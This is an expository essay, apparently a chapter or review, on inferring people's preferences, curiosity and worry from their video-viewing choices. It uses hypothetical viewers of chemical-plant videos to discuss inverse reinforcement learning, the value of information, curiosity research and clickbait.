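This ambiguity is worse than the one about Ben's bedtime. We could resolve that one by watching him in different circumstances, but a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce whatever he does in any circumstances. Yet people judge each other's wants and weaknesses every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. A good candidate would be the assumption that people living beside chemical plants don't hope for leaks.

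### Someone who knows everything has no reason to look

Standard IRL also assumes that the person already knows what state the world is in. This is harmless for a chess player, who can see the whole board. It causes particular problems when the behavior is attention, because someone may watch a video to find out something they don't yet know.

Suppose Ben already knew whether there was a leak. Watching would then teach him nothing, and he would do the same afterward as if he hadn't watched. The only thing that could favor watching is the reward of watching itself, *U*(watch), compared with *U*(stop). Under noisy rationality,

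log [P(watch) / P(stop)] = α · [*U*(watch) − *U*(stop)]

If Ben watches more often than not, the left side is positive, so *U*(watch) must be larger than *U*(stop). The algorithm has no other variable that could explain his watching, so it infers that he likes what he looks at. If anxiety makes him check more often, it infers that he likes it more.

Once the model allows that Ben may not know, the right side gains another term, *V*, for what he stands to gain by finding out:

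log [P(watch) / P(stop)] = α · [*U*(watch) − *U*(stop) + *V*]

For a worried person, *V* is the value of information, meaning how much better they expect their decision to be after an observation than before it. A curious person such as Ana needs a term for information gain, because she finds learning worthwhile even if no decision depends on it. Suppose α = 1, stopping is worth 0, and the observed frequency of watching requires the bracket to equal 1. Liking the videos is only one of several things that could explain that total. Dev's total could be 1 for liking the videos and 0 for information, since he learns nothing he needs. Ben's could be −1 for an unpleasant video plus 2 for the chance of a warning.

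*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the error with a simulated agent crossing a room to reach a target. The agent could sense its position only roughly, and less accurately the farther it was from a light. It therefore moved away from the target to the light, found out where it was, and then turned back to the target, even though the simulation gave it no preference for the light.

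The researchers then tried to infer the agent's goals from 100 of its paths using two methods. A standard method, which didn't model what the agent could perceive, identified the target correctly but also inferred a preference for being in that part of the room. Their own method had no access to the agent's beliefs either, so it kept a probability distribution over what the agent might believe about its position. At each step, it predicted the next movement and revised the distribution based on where the agent went. It estimated the agent's preference for the light as close to the true value of zero and attributed the detour to poor perception.

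The light in this simulation plays the same part as the videos in Ben's evening, and the standard method makes the same mistake as the platform. But the researchers built into the successful method how the agent plans and what form the loss of accuracy takes, and the simulated agent matched both assumptions. To do as well with Ben, a platform would have to know how much he could learn about a leak from each video, which depends on what he already knows.

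*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out part of a person's situation, the learned reward can absorb their beliefs and constraints. Ben's address is missing from the model, so his fear appears in the learned reward as a liking for chemical plants. Adding beliefs to the model, however, gives the observer more to infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behavior reveals about an agent's whole picture of the world, and treats that picture as only partly identifiable too.

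### Inferring beliefs and weaknesses along with wants

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is the best-known attempt to infer all of this together. Its simulated agent walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat, and can choose between a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The agent may be ignorant, with false beliefs about which places are open, and inconsistent, making plans and then abandoning them.

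Inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the agent would rather take $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day it changes its mind and takes the $100. A naive agent doesn't foresee such changes, so it sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

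The observer's model has five unknowns: how much the agent values each restaurant, what it believes, how steeply it discounts the future, how noisy its choices are, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or neither. Bayes' rule gives a probability for every combination, based on the path the agent took. If the agent ends up in the donut store, there are two main explanations. Either its choices are very noisy, or it is naive and values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

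The longer route to the cafe runs past the noodle shop, and in one version of the example the shop is closed. An agent that takes this route may be avoiding the donuts, or it may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. The second explanation works only if the agent was fairly sure the shop was open and liked noodles a lot. If it didn't expect the shop to be open, we can't infer anything from its path about its taste for noodles. An observer who assumed the agent knew everything would have to rule out the noodle explanation from the start, just as one who assumed Ben knew everything would have to rule out that he is checking for a leak that hasn't happened.

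In the last example, the observer sees the same agent take three walks, two ending at the donut store and one at the vegetarian cafe. A count of its choices favors donuts. So does a model that assumes the agent is consistent, which has to treat the cafe trip as noise. The full model, which allows for inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because it can explain the long route there as an effort to avoid temptation and the donut trips as failures to avoid it. The probability rises if the observer initially considers very noisy choices less likely.

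Evans and colleagues had no real preferences to check these answers against, so they compared them with the judgments of people who saw the same paths. They told 120 people that the agent knew the neighborhood and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. Of 50 other people who saw the three walks, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the cafe.

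That last figure is 27 people out of 50, and the paper's margin of 7 points includes an even split. It shows that many people are willing to set aside a simple count of choices, but hardly that people in general are. The written explanations are better evidence, since people offered false beliefs and temptation as reasons without being prompted. The model's agreement with human judges also can't show that the judges are right. If Armstrong and Mindermann are correct, the judges make normative assumptions of their own, and the model matches them partly because the researchers chose a set of possible agents that people find natural.

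### Behavior as a sonar echo

A model of this kind uses a psychologist's knowledge to connect what a person does to what is in their mind. An inversion problem is any task in which the goal is to know a mental state but the data record only behavior. *The Inversion Problem*, by Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, compares this task to sonar. A submarine commander wants a picture of the surrounding sea but has only the times that sound takes to come back. To turn those times into distances, the commander needs to know from physics how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

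Kleinberg and his co-authors think behavioral data are more likely to mislead than sonar data because they seem to need no interpretation. A click on a video looks like a statement about the video, whereas a sonar echo clearly has to be interpreted. They also argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because it helps predict what people will do but not infer what they think or want from what they do.

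Their example of a radiologist shows what sort of data would help. Hospitals train software on the diagnoses radiologists wrote down, but want it to learn the radiologists' considered judgment. Errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. With a record of how long each doctor had been at work, the software could give less weight to diagnoses made by tired doctors, but such software typically doesn't collect it. Without that record, training on more x-rays would only make the software better at reproducing tired doctors' diagnoses.

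The analogy makes psychological models seem somewhat easier to test than they are. An engineer can test a sonar model by sending a diver to measure the distance, but nobody can inspect Ben's preferences directly. Kleinberg and his co-authors concede in a footnote that we can't hope to measure true preferences. The best available checks are indirect, such as whether a model correctly predicts what people do when their circumstances change.

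### What would settle the motive

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the three decision models IRL researchers use most can all be highly sensitive to errors in the discount factor or the transition rule, and to small disturbances in the observed behavior. A platform is likely to get the transition rule wrong for Ben, because it may assume that watching leads only to the next video, when for him it leads to knowing whether to leave town.

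These results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be milder. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a bad decision model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a better model reduced them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also offers a reassuring guarantee. If a person is slightly mistaken about their goal, or chooses more or less noisily than the observer supposes, the reward an algorithm learns still carries over to new circumstances about as well as the person's own behavior would. But this holds only if some reward close to the true one explains what the person does. "Likes chemical plants" isn't close to "dreads a leak", so the guarantee doesn't cover Ben.

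*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates two kinds of error. Statistical misspecification means that the formulas an analyst fits are too crude to describe the behavior. Behavioral misspecification means that the person doesn't decide in the way the analyst assumes. In the second case, the algorithm still returns a definite reward, but it may not be the person's own. More flexible software can fix the first kind of error without fixing the second.

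Several extra assumptions would make the reward identifiable. One is to fix the reward of a single action, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action, in every state. If we know what stopping is worth, we can work out what watching is worth from how often people choose each. They describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in installments, in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting the story at zero. That is reasonable for a novel, but Ben feels uneasy when he closes the app. Suppose stopping is worth −1 to him and watching is worth 0. An analyst who sets stopping at 0 will conclude that watching is worth 1, the same as for Dev. The model will still fit Ben's behavior perfectly, which is why Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous".

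We could also assume that we know what people believe. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which is doubtful for anyone estimating the chance of an industrial accident. Alternatively, we could assume that we know what people want and infer what they believe. Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers who take that as given can infer from their serves what the players believe about where to aim. If we were certain that Ben wanted only to avoid a leak, we could likewise infer from his viewing how likely he thinks one is.

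Sometimes it isn't necessary to identify the motive. Google Maps applied IRL to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent, according to Rawat and Rust. Drivers mostly take a road to get somewhere, so a mistake about motive is unlikely to do much harm. Rawat and Rust also point out that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same whichever of the rewards that fit the behavior is the true one. But there is still relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly, as most of a platform's customers do.

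For a platform, the most promising addition is probably a change of circumstances. Rawat and Rust report a proof that observing someone in two environments, where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, identifies their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes the person is noisily rational in both. Suppose the platform offers all four viewers a leak alert they can trust. Ben would no longer learn anything he needs to know by watching, so he should watch much less, while Dev should carry on as before.

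If Ben does stop watching, a skeptic could still say that he loved the videos and that the alert triggered a perverse urge to give them up. Nothing in the log would refute this, so we would have to reject it by assuming that people usually stop looking for what they need once they have it. Chloe would also still watch exactly as much as Dev after the alert, because she was never looking for a leak.

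## Inferring curiosity from choices

Each video Ana watches leaves her with less to learn, so her circumstances change on their own, whereas Ben's would change only if someone built a leak alert. If a model of her choices includes a term for what she expects to learn, we may be able to tell from her record whether she likes videos about the plant or only wants to understand the plant.

### Adding what there is to learn

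The simplest way to model curiosity is to add it to the value of each option:

U = E[reward] + *c* · E[information gain]

The letter E means "expected". Reward is what the person gets from an option apart from learning anything. Information gain is how much we expect an observation to change or sharpen the person's beliefs. The number *c* is the strength of their curiosity. If *c* is zero, they ignore what they could learn, and if it is negative, they avoid learning.

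Information gain is often measured in bits. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the reactor has a second cooling system. A video that settles the question gives her one bit. If she were already 90 percent sure, she could expect only 0.47 bits, because the video would probably confirm what she thought, and if she were certain, she could expect none.

Information gain also differs from uncertainty. The next toss of a fair coin is as uncertain as a toss can be, but someone who knows the coin is fair learns nothing about the coin by tossing it again.

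Now let Ana choose between video A, a song she knows well, and video B, an explanation of the cooling system. She picks B with probability

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (U_B − U_A)))

where β, like α earlier, sets how reliably she picks the better option. Let β = 5 and *c* = 1.

| | Value of A | Value of B | How often Ana picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cooling system is new to her | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 73% |
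| When she understands most of it | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 27% |

An algorithm that assumes *c* = 0 can explain her choices only by reward. It calculates from the 73 percent that B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, when it is 0.3 lower. Once she picks B only 27 percent of the time, the algorithm must infer that her tastes have reversed, though they haven't changed.

With both rows, we can work out her curiosity and her tastes together. The drop from 73 to 27 percent means that B's value relative to A's fell by 0.4. Its information gain also fell by 0.4, so *c* must be 1. In the first row B was ahead by 0.2, of which information contributed 0.5, so its reward must be 0.3 lower than A's. Even if we didn't know β, we could tell from the two rows that she likes A more. But we need to know how much she could learn from each video at each stage, and we have to assume that she didn't just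 get bored.

### Decoding a rat's curiosity

*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* (Konaka and Naoki, 2023) presents a method that estimates both what an animal believes and how curious it is. In the task, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option gives either a reward or nothing, and the animal has to learn how often each one gives a reward.

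Their model animal keeps an estimate of each option's chance of giving a reward and tracks how confident it is in that estimate. When it picks an option, it moves the estimate toward the outcome, moving it further if it was unsure, and usually becomes more confident. It also assumes that the chances drift over time, so it loses confidence in its estimate for the option it didn't pick, although the estimate itself stays the same. As its confidence falls, it has more to learn from picking that option. It chooses by the formula above, except that *c* can change from one trial to the next.

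An observer sees only the animal's choices and rewards. To estimate its beliefs, confidence and curiosity, Konaka and Naoki assume that curiosity changes by random steps, and they track 100,000 candidate combinations of the three. After every choice, they give more weight to the candidates under which that choice was likely. Finally, they work backward through the trials so that later choices can also correct the estimates for earlier trials.

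Simulations of animals showed when such decoding is possible. One simulated animal sought only rewards (*c* = 0), and another sought only information (*c* = 10).

| How often each option pays | Reward seeker prefers | Information seeker prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Left never, right half the time | Right | Right |
| Left half the time, right always | Right | Left |

The information seeker chooses the option whose outcome is hard to predict. In the first arrangement, that option also has the rewards, so the two animals can be told apart by their preferences only in the second arrangement. A third animal, with *c* = −10, stuck with whichever option it happened to pick first. In the first arrangement, it settled on the left in 505 of 1,000 runs and on the right in 495.

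Konaka and Naoki then applied the method to 390 choices by a real rat, from an earlier experiment in which the chances of reward changed abruptly. The rat's estimated curiosity was negative on almost every trial, so it preferred the option it was surer about. They consider this reasonable for a starved animal that needs food it can count on. The rat's estimated curiosity rose when the chances changed.

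Konaka and Naoki tested the method on simulated animals whose curiosity was known, and it recovered the true values. They also simulated an animal with no curiosity 1,000 times, and fewer than 1 percent of the runs gave an average as low as the rat's. These checks show that the method works on an animal that decides as the model assumes, but they don't show that rats decide that way. In Q-learning, a standard alternative model, the animal has no curiosity and its choices just become more or less random over time. Because both models have a number that can change on every trial, either can fit any record arbitrarily closely, and Konaka and Naoki concede that telling them apart by fit "must be essentially impossible".

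They reject another alternative, in which the desire for reward varies, because it implies that a starved rat sometimes stops wanting food. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowledge of hungry animals, not from the record of choices. It is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said we can't avoid.

Habit could also explain the rat's behavior. An animal that tends to repeat its last choice will seem to avoid uncertainty, because it is usually surest about the option it has just tried. Models of human choice often include a separate term for repetition. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, for example, people's choices depend on expected reward, uncertainty and whether they picked the same option last time. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* found that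 people still seek out uncertain options after accounting for repetition. But they don't do so in every task. *Attenuation of dopamine-modulated prefrontal value signals underlies probabilistic reward learning deficits* found that uncertainty about an option made people value it less, and that habit explained their choices less well. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that *c* is positive, or that a value estimated from someone's choice of films also applies to their choice of news.

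### Exploring in order to choose better later

People also explore because they expect to use what they find, even when they aren't curious. In Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, 25 people collected apples by choosing between two paths over 120 rounds. The safe path always gave 6 apples. The risky path averaged 9.6 in good rounds and 2.4 in bad ones, and participants could give a ranger one apple to learn which kind of round it was. They usually did when they had the chance. A model with separate terms for information fitted their choices better than two models that learned only from rewards.

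But someone who cared only about apples would also have paid. Without the ranger's help, either path gives 6 apples on average. With it, a person can take the risky path in good rounds and the safe path in bad ones, for an average of 7.8, or 6.8 after paying the ranger. Participants sometimes took the risky path even when they knew the round was bad, which gives 3.6 fewer apples on average than the safe path. This is better evidence that they valued information, though they may have wanted it to use in later rounds.

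When someone explores to earn larger rewards later, their choices can reveal how large those rewards are. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies an observer who sees which of several slot machines a player picks each time, but not what the machine pays. If the player already knew the best machine, they would use only that one, and the observer would learn that the others were worse but not by how much. A player who is still learning soon gives up on a machine that pays far less than the best, but takes longer to abandon one that pays almost as much.

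For example, a player might use two machines in turn until their average payouts differ by more than twice a margin of error, then drop the worse one. In one standard rule, the margin is √(2 ln *T* / *n*), where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is how often the player has tried each machine. An observer who knows the rule can calculate the margin when the player drops a machine, and double it to estimate the gap between the two. If *T* is 10,000, dropping a machine after 295 tries of each implies a gap of about 0.5, and dropping it after 1,842 implies about 0.2.

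The accuracy of such estimates depends on the player's regret, which is the total payout lost by not using the best machine every time. With two machines, regret is the gap Δ multiplied by the number of tries *n* on the worse one. As in an opinion poll, the error of an estimate based on *n* tries is roughly 1/√*n*. Replacing *n* with regret/Δ gives

error ≈ √(Δ / regret)

Guo and colleagues prove that no estimation method can beat this by more than a constant factor, whatever rule the player follows. Their own methods come close to this limit for two common learning rules. The observer's error halves only if the player's regret is four times as large, so the observer learns most from players who take a long time to settle.

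Exploration is evidence about rewards only if what a player finds affects how long they keep exploring. Suppose a player picks slot machines at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one that has paid best. The random picks would look the same whatever the machines paid, so an observer can't learn anything about the payouts from them.

If Dev tries two channels about heavy industry and drops one after three videos, an observer could reasonably infer that he found it much worse than the other. The same inference would be wrong for Ana, who drops a channel when it has answered her question. Guo and colleagues model a player who explores only to earn more later, so their method would treat Ana's departure as evidence that she found the channel worse.

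Guo and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the player's rule, and they leave players who choose partly at random, as people do, to later research. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) covers such players, but its observer never sees the rewards and tries to recover only what the player currently believes about each option. A platform would then learn what Dev thinks of a channel so far, which may differ from what he would think after ten more videos. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use two different models of people whose choices improve over time. They prove that some methods of inferring such people's preferences are reliable, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

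### Noticing a gap

So far, we have modeled curiosity as a number that multiplies information gain. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) instead describes it as a feeling of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge. This feeling is intense, short-lived and associated with impulsiveness, and satisfying it tends to be disappointing.

On this account, a person with a lot to learn becomes curious only after noticing that something is missing. Before the first video, Ana knew nothing about cooling systems and probably never wondered about them. She began to wonder when a tour guide mentioned that the reaction could run away and then moved on to the canteen. Her curiosity was therefore highest somewhere in the middle, even though she had the most to learn at the start. The speed of learning may matter too. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), research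 now suggests that people are drawn more by how fast their uncertainty is falling than by the uncertainty itself.

Some people also look for information because they expect to enjoy it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes curiosity from wanting information for a decision, and from wanting to dwell on good news and ignore bad news. Dev might click on a report about the plant's safety award because he enjoys thinking about it. If the formula has no term for this, it will count his pleasure as curiosity or reward, depending on how new the report is to him.

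Recommender systems have begun to use these ideas. Li and Tuzhilin turned the information-gap theory into five axioms, derived a measure of curiosity from them, and found that it matched people's self-reported curiosity in a survey. When they added the measure to a large video-streaming service's recommendations, engagement was higher than under the existing system. The survey is good evidence that the measure tracks curiosity, but the rise in engagement is weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because arousing curiosity without satisfying it can also raise engagement. *A Serendipitous Recommendation System Considering User Curiosity* (2025) estimates curiosity from clicks and shares, without asking users anything. This works for very large numbers of people, but it depends on knowing why they clicked.

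### Looking at what one dislikes

Morbid curiosity is the wish to see death, violence or injury. Leontius might look at a corpse because finding out what it looks like is worth 0.7 to him, which outweighs a reward of −0.5 for the sight itself. The total is 0.2, so someone with no curiosity who mildly enjoyed the sight, with a reward of 0.2, would look exactly as often.

In *Choosing the negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) tested whether people choose to look at negative images. Participants saw brief cues and then chose which of two images to view. They chose scenes of people involved in death, violence or harm, such as war, more often than neutral images. They didn't prefer close-ups of injuries or attacking animals to neutral images, but still chose them in about 35 percent of trials. The results held across three studies, including one that replaced the visual cues with verbal descriptions. Participants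 given these descriptions already knew roughly what an image contained, so viewing it would mostly show them how it looked.

The experiments show that people deliberately choose unpleasant images, but curiosity may not be the only reason. *It matters what you see* notes that people who share an identity with the victims of an attack may feel compelled to bear witness, while people with less empathy and a stronger desire for sensation report more enjoyment of media violence. Varying how certain people are of what they will get can help separate enjoyment from curiosity. The model in *Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity* has separate weights for how likely an option is to provide a stimulating experience and how uncertain the person is about that. Someone who enjoys the experience should prefer an option that is certain to provide it, while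 someone who is only curious should lose interest once the outcome is certain.

Most platforms don't make this distinction, and the harm can be serious. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, young people with eating disorders told interviewers that they opened harmful TikTok videos about eating disorders out of what one of them called "morbid curiosity". They knew how the algorithm worked and said that watching such videos brought more of them. One participant felt tempted to open an account that posted this material and was disappointed in herself for looking. Another sought out distressing videos to keep the disorder going, rather than out of curiosity.

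### Headlines that withhold the answer

If people have to notice a gap in their knowledge before they become curious, a publisher can create one. The headline "You won't believe what this plant keeps in tank nine" makes readers aware of something they don't know, and they have to click to find out what it is. The formula uses expected information gain, which a headline can raise even if the article provides no information. Even readers with no interest in chemical plants may click.

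In August 2014 Facebook changed its rules to show less clickbait. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, defined clickbait as a link whose headline encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts had got many clicks, so the ranking system had shown them to more people. But when Facebook asked users what they preferred, 80 percent of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

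Facebook introduced two tests. If people clicked a link and came straight back, it took this as a sign that they hadn't found what they wanted. It also compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares, on the theory that people respond to what they find valuable. El-Arini and Tang gave no figures on how often a quick return meant disappointment.

Digiday pointed out that the first test could hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. A notice that the road past the plant is closed takes five seconds to read, and a reader who goes straight back to Facebook may have learned what they needed. A quick return shows that the reader's interest ended soon after the click, which can be because the article answered their question or because it obviously wasn't going to. An article that spreads a one-line answer over twelve pages would pass the first test. The second test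 helps with some of these cases, but people may be reluctant to press "like" on bad news, however useful.

Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook had begun measuring how long people spent with particular stories, and that in August 2016 it announced another change aimed at clickbait, very similar to the one from 2014. But reading time is no better for identifying motives. Chloe will spend a long time on an article full of false claims because she is checking each one.

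A platform could learn more by showing some readers the headline "Plant keeps only rainwater in tank nine" and others the teasing version. The article would be the same, but the first group would have much less to find out, so those who clicked anyway would probably want the article itself. The difference in clicks between the groups would estimate how much of the original interest was curiosity, as the two rows of Ana's table did.

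### Clicks that people come to regret

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between a moment of curiosity and a decision that something isn't interesting. They define "hesitation" as being unsure whether one is interested and needing more time or information to decide, and "tolerance" as continuing with something that first seemed appealing after realizing that it isn't.

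Two surveys run through a Chinese website for software developers drew 5,556 and 2,879 usable responses. In the first, 94 percent of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59 percent said they felt frustrated, felt annoyed or felt they had wasted time when they looked at something for a while and then found they weren't interested. Large majorities agreed that clicking on a product without doing anything further means a person isn't truly interested in it. But the question led them to that interpretation, which doesn't account for people like Ana, who might click on a pressure valve just to see how it works.

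Zou and colleagues next looked at records from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. People with more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active the next. On Taobao this may be partly an artifact, because the study measured tolerance by the number of items a person clicked without doing anything further, and activity by the number of items they clicked. Anyone who browsed unusually heavily in the first week would score high on tolerance and probably click less in the second, whether or not they regretted anything.

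Their experiment on a Chinese video platform is stronger evidence. The platform had counted every click as a sign of interest. For two groups of 80,000 users, it began to count a click as negative if the person then watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. For two other groups, it counted such clicks as weakly positive. Over seven days, the share of users who came back the next day rose in all four groups, by an average of 0.15 to 0.67 percent. These gains are small compared with the noise, since daily changes ranged from -1.8 to +2.7 percent, and all four groups would rise by chance one time in sixteen. Total viewing time fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percent in three groups and hardly changed in the fourth.

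If the gains are real, people watched less and were slightly more willing to return, as we would expect if the old system had been recommending videos that people clicked on and regretted. But the new rule doesn't distinguish disappointed viewers from satisfied ones. If Ana finds her explanation in the first minute and leaves, the platform will count the video that taught her the most as a failure. The rule would also have missed all four viewers on the evening of the ten videos, since each finished all ten.

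### When the question is answered

Ana's choices, the slot machines and the clickbait headlines all suggest the same test for curiosity, which is whether interest in a subject falls once the person has the answer. If it does, the earlier viewing was probably due to curiosity, and any remaining interest is a better guide to what the person likes. A researcher could test the four viewers by showing each a thorough explanation of the cooling system and then offering an eleventh video on the same material. Ana should be more likely than Dev to decline it.

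Boredom could produce the same result. Dev may like the plant and still be tired of it after ten videos. To tell the two apart, the platform could wait a week. Dev should then want to watch again without any prompt, whereas Ana should want to only if a video raises a new question. But people also forget. Konaka and Naoki's rat seemed to assume that an option's chance of giving a reward could move from 50 percent to 10 or 90 percent within ten trials, so what it learned soon went out of date. If Ana forgets how the cooling system works, she may return to the same video, and her record will look like that of someone who likes the plant.

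The test fails altogether for lasting fascination. If Ana becomes absorbed in chemical engineering, every answer will raise more questions, and her interest may grow for years. MPR News' *Is curiosity a positive or negative feeling?* (2017) explains that some psychologists distinguish curiosity that feels like an unmet need from curiosity that people pursue because they expect to enjoy it. An answer ends the need but may only increase the enjoyment. Once Ana is this absorbed, the difference between her and Dev may hardly matter for a recommender system, since both would welcome another video, as long as Ana's taught her something new.

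Persistent interest is therefore poor evidence of liking. Ben and Chloe won't lose interest after a good explanation either, so a platform that relied on this test would correctly identify Ana but keep treating the other two like Dev.

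## Inferring worry from monitoring

Any answer Ben gets is soon out of date, because a video of the plant running normally on Monday doesn't show whether it is running normally on Tuesday. On any evening, he could learn something that makes him leave the house. Unlike Ana's curiosity, his interest depends on a decision he may have to make, so we can measure it by the value of information.

### What a warning is worth

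The value of information is Ben's expected payoff if he decides after watching minus his expected payoff if he decides now. Suppose he thinks the probability of a leak tonight is 0.1. Staying home through a leak would mean a loss of 100, in whatever units he measures harm, and leaving for the night means a loss of 20 whether or not there is a leak. If he has to decide now, staying has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and leaving has a loss of 20, so he stays. If he can find out first, he leaves only when there is a leak, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 to him, and he should be willing to watch tedious video as long as the tedium is a loss of less than 8.

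Real videos are less reliable. Suppose a video would reveal a leak only half the time but never raise a false alarm. Ben's expected loss is then 0.05 × 20 for leaks the video reveals plus 0.05 × 100 for leaks it misses. The total is 6, down from 10 without the video, so the video is worth 4 to him. A video that could at most raise his estimate from 0.1 to 0.15 is worth nothing to him, because he would still stay. Ana might still be glad to watch it, because she would learn something.

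Suppose a woman across town collects old pressure gauges, and the plant occasionally leaves a crate of discarded ones at the gate for anyone to take. She thinks the probability of a crate tonight is 0.1. It would be worth 100 to her, and driving over to look costs 20. If she has to decide now, she stays home, because the trip would bring her 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 on average. If she could check a video first, she would go only when the crate was there and gain 80 each time. Her average gain would be 0.1 × 80 = 8, so the information is worth 8 to her too.

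| Probability of the event | Ben decides now | Ben finds out first | Collector decides now | Collector finds out first | Value of information to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 (stays) | −2 | 0 (stays) | 8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | −20 (either) | −4 | 0 (either) | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | −20 (leaves) | −18 | 70 (goes) | 72 | 2 |

The value of checking is the same for Ben and the collector at every probability, because it depends only on how much better or worse acting is than staying home. If the event happens, acting is better by 80 for both, since Ben loses 20 instead of 100 and the collector gains 80 instead of nothing. If it doesn't happen, acting is worse by 20 for both. The collector's payoffs are Ben's with 100 added whenever the event happens, and the extra 100 doesn't change either one's choices because neither can affect whether the event happens. Checking therefore shows how much is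 at stake for someone, but not whether they fear the event or hope for it.

More worry doesn't always mean more watching, either. Information is worth most to Ben at a probability of 0.2, where staying and leaving seem equally good to him, and it loses value as he becomes more certain either way. If the time and unease of each check amount to a loss of 1, checking is worthwhile only while his estimate is between 0.0125 and 0.95. Above 0.95, he should leave without checking. If he stopped watching because he had gone to his sister's for the night, a platform might conclude that he had lost interest in the plant.

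### Telling fear from hope

What people do after they get the news is the most direct evidence of their motive. If a leak begins, Ben drives away from the plant, and if a crate appears, the collector drives toward it. But when the probability of either event is 0.1, both of them stay home after nine checks in ten, and we can't tell from those checks which of them is afraid. A video platform also rarely has data on what its viewers do offline after they get the news.

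We could also ask whether someone would pay to make the event less likely. This works even if the event never happens, because the answer depends on the 100 that made no difference to their other choices. Without a warning, Ben would pay up to 5 to cut the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.05, since his expected cost would fall from 10 to 5. With a perfect warning system he would pay only 1, because he would get away in time. The collector would pay nothing to make a crate less likely. If she could learn of crates in advance, she would pay up to 4 to raise their probability from 0.05 to 0.1.

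Instead of money, Ben might give up an evening to speak at a hearing on tank inspections. If he doesn't, that proves little, because one speaker hardly changes the odds and he may be leaving the work to his neighbors.

A further test is whether checking stops when nothing can be done. If the only road out of Ben's street is closed and the collector's car has broken down, both will stay home whatever they learn, so information is worth 0 to them at every probability. If they were watching only in order to decide, they should stop. Ana and Dev should carry on, since they weren't deciding anything. The test separates monitoring from curiosity or enjoyment, but it can't separate Ben from the collector.

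An observer who applies this test has to be sure that the person has no options. With the road closed, Ben could still shut the windows, telephone his mother or go to bed in his clothes. If he goes on watching, we may have overlooked something he could do.

### Checking that doesn't stop

Some worried people keep checking even when they know they can't do anything. Relief explains less of this checking than it seems to. Suppose Ben's dread is proportional to the probability of a leak, so that it is 10 when the probability is 0.1 and 100 when he is certain. Nine checks in ten find no leak and lower his dread to 0, and one finds a leak and raises it to 100, so his average dread after checking is still 10.

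Checking relieves him on average only if not knowing is unpleasant in itself. If his dread at a probability of 0.1 is 30 rather than 10, a check that settles the matter lowers it by 20 on average, even if he can't leave the house. Or he may have learned a habit from the nine reassurances that one bad night would be too short to break. In both cases he fails the test, because he keeps watching when the information can't improve any decision. An algorithm that ruled out fear for that reason would have to attribute his viewing to curiosity or pleasure.

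The timing of the checks is some help in telling worry from ordinary monitoring. Someone monitoring a plant has a reason to look again once enough time has passed for something to have changed. An anxious checker may look again after five minutes, or replay the same all-clear, because the doubt has returned without a new cause. Dev might also replay a video, so repetition alone isn't enough to infer worry.

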